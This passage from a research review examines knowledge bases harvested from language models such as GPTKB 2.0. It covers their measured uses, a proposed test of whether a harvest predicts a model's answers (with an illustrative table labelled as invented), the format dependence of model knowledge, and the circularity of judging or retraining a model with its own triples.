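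An earlier experiment found almost no benefit from self-checking. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 supply the tails of triples and then label statements such as "Niger neighbours Libya" true or false. They kept this step for the five of the twelve relations where it had helped on development data. Even on that data, only 61 percent of the answers it removed were wrong. On the test data, precision rose from 78.2 to 79.8 percent, but recall fell, and F1 fell from 67.9 to 67.6. Newer models are probably better at checking themselves, but a model that has firmly learned something false will tend to confirm it.

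Parović and colleagues mention search and recommendation as uses for knowledge bases, but tested neither. They suspect the errors could limit the practical value of large collections. Hao and colleagues suggest that BertNet's triples could support information access and decision making, but report no test of them in another task.

### Demonstrations and measured benefits

GPTKB 2.0, the disambiguated harvest from GPT-5.1, works as a database. Its website accepts queries in SPARQL, a standard language for searching triples. One query counts the names merged into each entity, and the United States has the most, with 128. One program translates ordinary questions, such as what Budapest is known for, into SPARQL. Another links names in a user's text to entries in the harvest. In a text that mentions Mercury twice, it linked one mention to the planet and the other to the Roman god, although the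 planet is the more frequent meaning in GPTKB 2.0.

These are demonstrations, and although Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the triples and of the entity merging, they didn't measure whether using the triples gives people better answers. The triples seem unlikely to improve the answer to a single question, because GPT-5.1 can answer it directly, possibly with facts that the harvest lacks. The database is more promising for questions about thousands of entities at once, which would otherwise take thousands of prompts. A test of the linking program could compare its results using GPTKB 2.0 with its results using Wikidata, especially for the 37 percent of GPTKB 2.0's entities that Wikidata doesn't list.

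Such tests have to separate errors in the triples from errors in the query. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares answers from several kinds of sources and finds that some apparent conflicts arise because a model chooses the wrong entity or relation when it writes the SPARQL query. This happens more often with complex questions than with simple ones. A wrong answer about Budapest might therefore come from the query rather than from what GPT-5.1 stated.

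Recent question-answering systems also use triples from models, but they generate them for each question. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), the model lists the entities in a question and the relations between them before it answers. Writing these out could help for the same reason that any written reasoning helps a model recall facts, so a good control would have the model write equally long notes in ordinary sentences. *Joint Knowledge Base Completion and Question Answering by Combining Large Language Models* (2026) also has a model generate triples for a question, but then corrects them against an existing knowledge base because the model "frequently generates unreliable triples". Neither method uses a stored harvest like GPTKB, so gains from these methods would not show that such a harvest is useful.

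### Predicting the model's answers

A harvest used as a guide to a model has to pass a different test, which is whether people can use it to predict the model's answers to questions that the harvesting program never asked. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* describes harvesting as a way to "reverse-engineer internals of closed-source models" and reveal their beliefs, and *Epistemic Twins* calls the result a symbolic approximation of the model. If these descriptions are right, the harvest should pass this test.

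Suppose researchers draw 100 triples at random from a harvest and write a new question about each. Before asking the model, they record the answer that the harvest implies. They also record the answer in Wikidata, as a baseline. The baseline is necessary because a good model gives the right answer to most questions, so an ordinary encyclopedia would predict most of its answers too. The numbers in this table are invented:

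| | Questions | Harvest predicts the model's answer | Wikidata predicts it | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest and Wikidata agree | 88 | 84 | 84 | 4 |
| Harvest and Wikidata disagree | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 91 | 87 | 6 |

A success rate of 91 percent sounds impressive, but Wikidata reaches 87 percent without any information about this model. Only the 12 disagreements can separate the two. If $d$ is the share of questions on which they disagree, and $h$ and $w$ are the success rates of the harvest and Wikidata on those questions, the harvest's overall lead is

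$$d(h-w)=0.12\times\left(\tfrac{7}{12}-\tfrac{3}{12}\right)=0.04$$

The lead is small mainly because disagreements are rare. It is also weak evidence, since a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen by chance about a third of the time. The same proportions over ten times as many questions would rule out chance as a plausible explanation.

Real harvests would also have few disagreements. In the evaluation by Giordano and Razniewski, outside sources contradicted 6.7 percent of GPT-5.4's triples. A random sample of 1,000 triples would include about 67 informative cases, and researchers could save money by asking only about those. In one preliminary run, GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect of the Donald L. Conner House and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. Wikipedia contradicts both claims. Researchers could ask the model who designed the house, or which state someone would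 have to visit to see it.

If GPT-5.4 answered "Bruce Goff" and "Oklahoma", the false triples would describe the model well. If it gave Wikipedia's answers, the triples were probably slips that the request for a long list had encouraged. If its answers kept changing, neither the triples nor Wikipedia would describe it well. For GPTKB 2.0, a false triple that doesn't match the model's answers might also come from a merging error.

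Wikidata can't serve as a baseline for entities it doesn't list, but triples harvested from another model could. If Llama's triples predicted GPT-5.1's answers as well as GPT-5.1's own triples did, the GPT-5.1 harvest would reveal something language models have in common and little about GPT-5.1 in particular.

A brief search found no published test of this kind. *ThinkEval* (2025) comes fairly close. It extracts triples from a model's answers and turns them into new questions, such as who teaches Ancient Runes to Hermione Granger, to find inconsistencies after someone has edited a fact in the model. It is meant to evaluate editing methods, so it doesn't compare a harvest with a reference as predictors. The audit of GPTKB v1.5 also asked GPT-4.1 new questions about people's spouses, but only for pairs where the harvest lacked the reverse triple.

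### Why the kind of question matters

The best published evidence on how such a test might turn out is *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026). They tested whether a model that can state a fact in one kind of task can also use it in others. They asked the open model OLMo-3-7B about 230 well-known facts, such as countries' capitals, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model saved during training, so Elhelo and colleagues could find when it first got each fact right in each format.

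If all the formats drew on one stored fact, a model that could state the capital of France and already handle multiple-choice questions in general should also pick Paris from a list. In 47.9 percent of 1,031 such cases, OLMo didn't yet get the fact right in the other format. The figure for a version with 32 billion weights was 50.3 percent. A fact could still appear in the other format later in training, so a finished model wouldn't necessarily fail half of these questions.

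Their analysis of the finished 7-billion-weight model is more relevant to a harvest. If knowing a fact and being good at a format were independent, the log-probability of a right answer to fact $f$ in format $t$ would be a sum of an average $\mu$, a term $a_f$ for the fact and a term $b_t$ for the format. Elhelo and colleagues tested whether it also needs a term $c_{ft}$ for the particular combination:

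$$\log P_{ft}=\mu+a_f+b_t+c_{ft}+\text{variation between wordings}$$

The combination term explained 23 percent of the variance, so a triple obtained in one format is useful but incomplete evidence about answers in another format, even for facts as familiar as these.

In their results, facts that OLMo first learned to write out carried over to most other formats in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the formats. Facts it first learned to recognize, for example in multiple choice, did so in 3 to 42 percent of cases. This is encouraging for harvests such as GPTKB, which has the model write out its facts. A prediction test should still report its results separately for each format, because a harvest that predicts answers to open questions might do much worse on multiple choice.

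### Judging or training a model with its own triples

If someone uses GPTKB 2.0 as the answer key for a test of GPT-5.1, any mistake that GPT-5.1 repeats from the harvest will count as correct. A high score would show that GPT-5.1 is consistent, which is what the prediction test measures, but not that its answers are true.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues more broadly that when a model judges a system that works with the same set of propositions, the evaluation becomes "self-licensing". This is too strong if it means that self-checks are worthless, because a model asked to verify an answer sometimes uses information that it didn't use when it wrote the answer. But Parović and colleagues could tell that self-checking had improved their triples only because they compared them with Wikidata.

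Giordano and Razniewski's evaluation avoids most of this problem, because their judge relied on outside documents and was not one of the models they ranked. When they tested the judge, it accepted 91.5 percent of triples taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2 percent after they replaced the tails with ones from other entities. Some overlap remains, because Llama 4 Scout, one of the ranked models, also helped select the subjects and extracted the reference triples. It finished second to last, so any advantage was small.

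Retraining a model on its own triples raises a related problem. Training on samples from a teacher $P_t$ adjusts a student $P_s$ to minimize

$$H(P_t,P_s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_t}\left[-\log P_s(y)\right]$$

The student's average loss on the teacher's samples is smallest when the student matches the teacher. If both are the same model and nobody filters or alters the samples, the loss is already at its minimum, so on average the model has nothing to learn from them. Any lasting improvement must come from elsewhere in the process. In West and colleagues' experiment, much of it came from human labels. A student trained on their unfiltered triples also beat GPT-3 by 5 points, perhaps, as they suggest, because it specialized in a single kind of commonsense knowledge.

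The process can add errors just as easily. If GPT-5.1 trained on a triple with a merging error, such as the one about the wrong Eleonora Gonzaga, it could learn a falsehood it had never stated.

Retraining would also spoil the prediction test, because the model's agreement with the harvest would then come from training on it. Anyone can download GPTKB 2.0, so it may also end up in later models' training data by accident. If one of those models repeated a GPT-5.1 mistake, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the mistake came from the published harvest. Keeping a random part of each harvest unpublished would give them triples for comparison.
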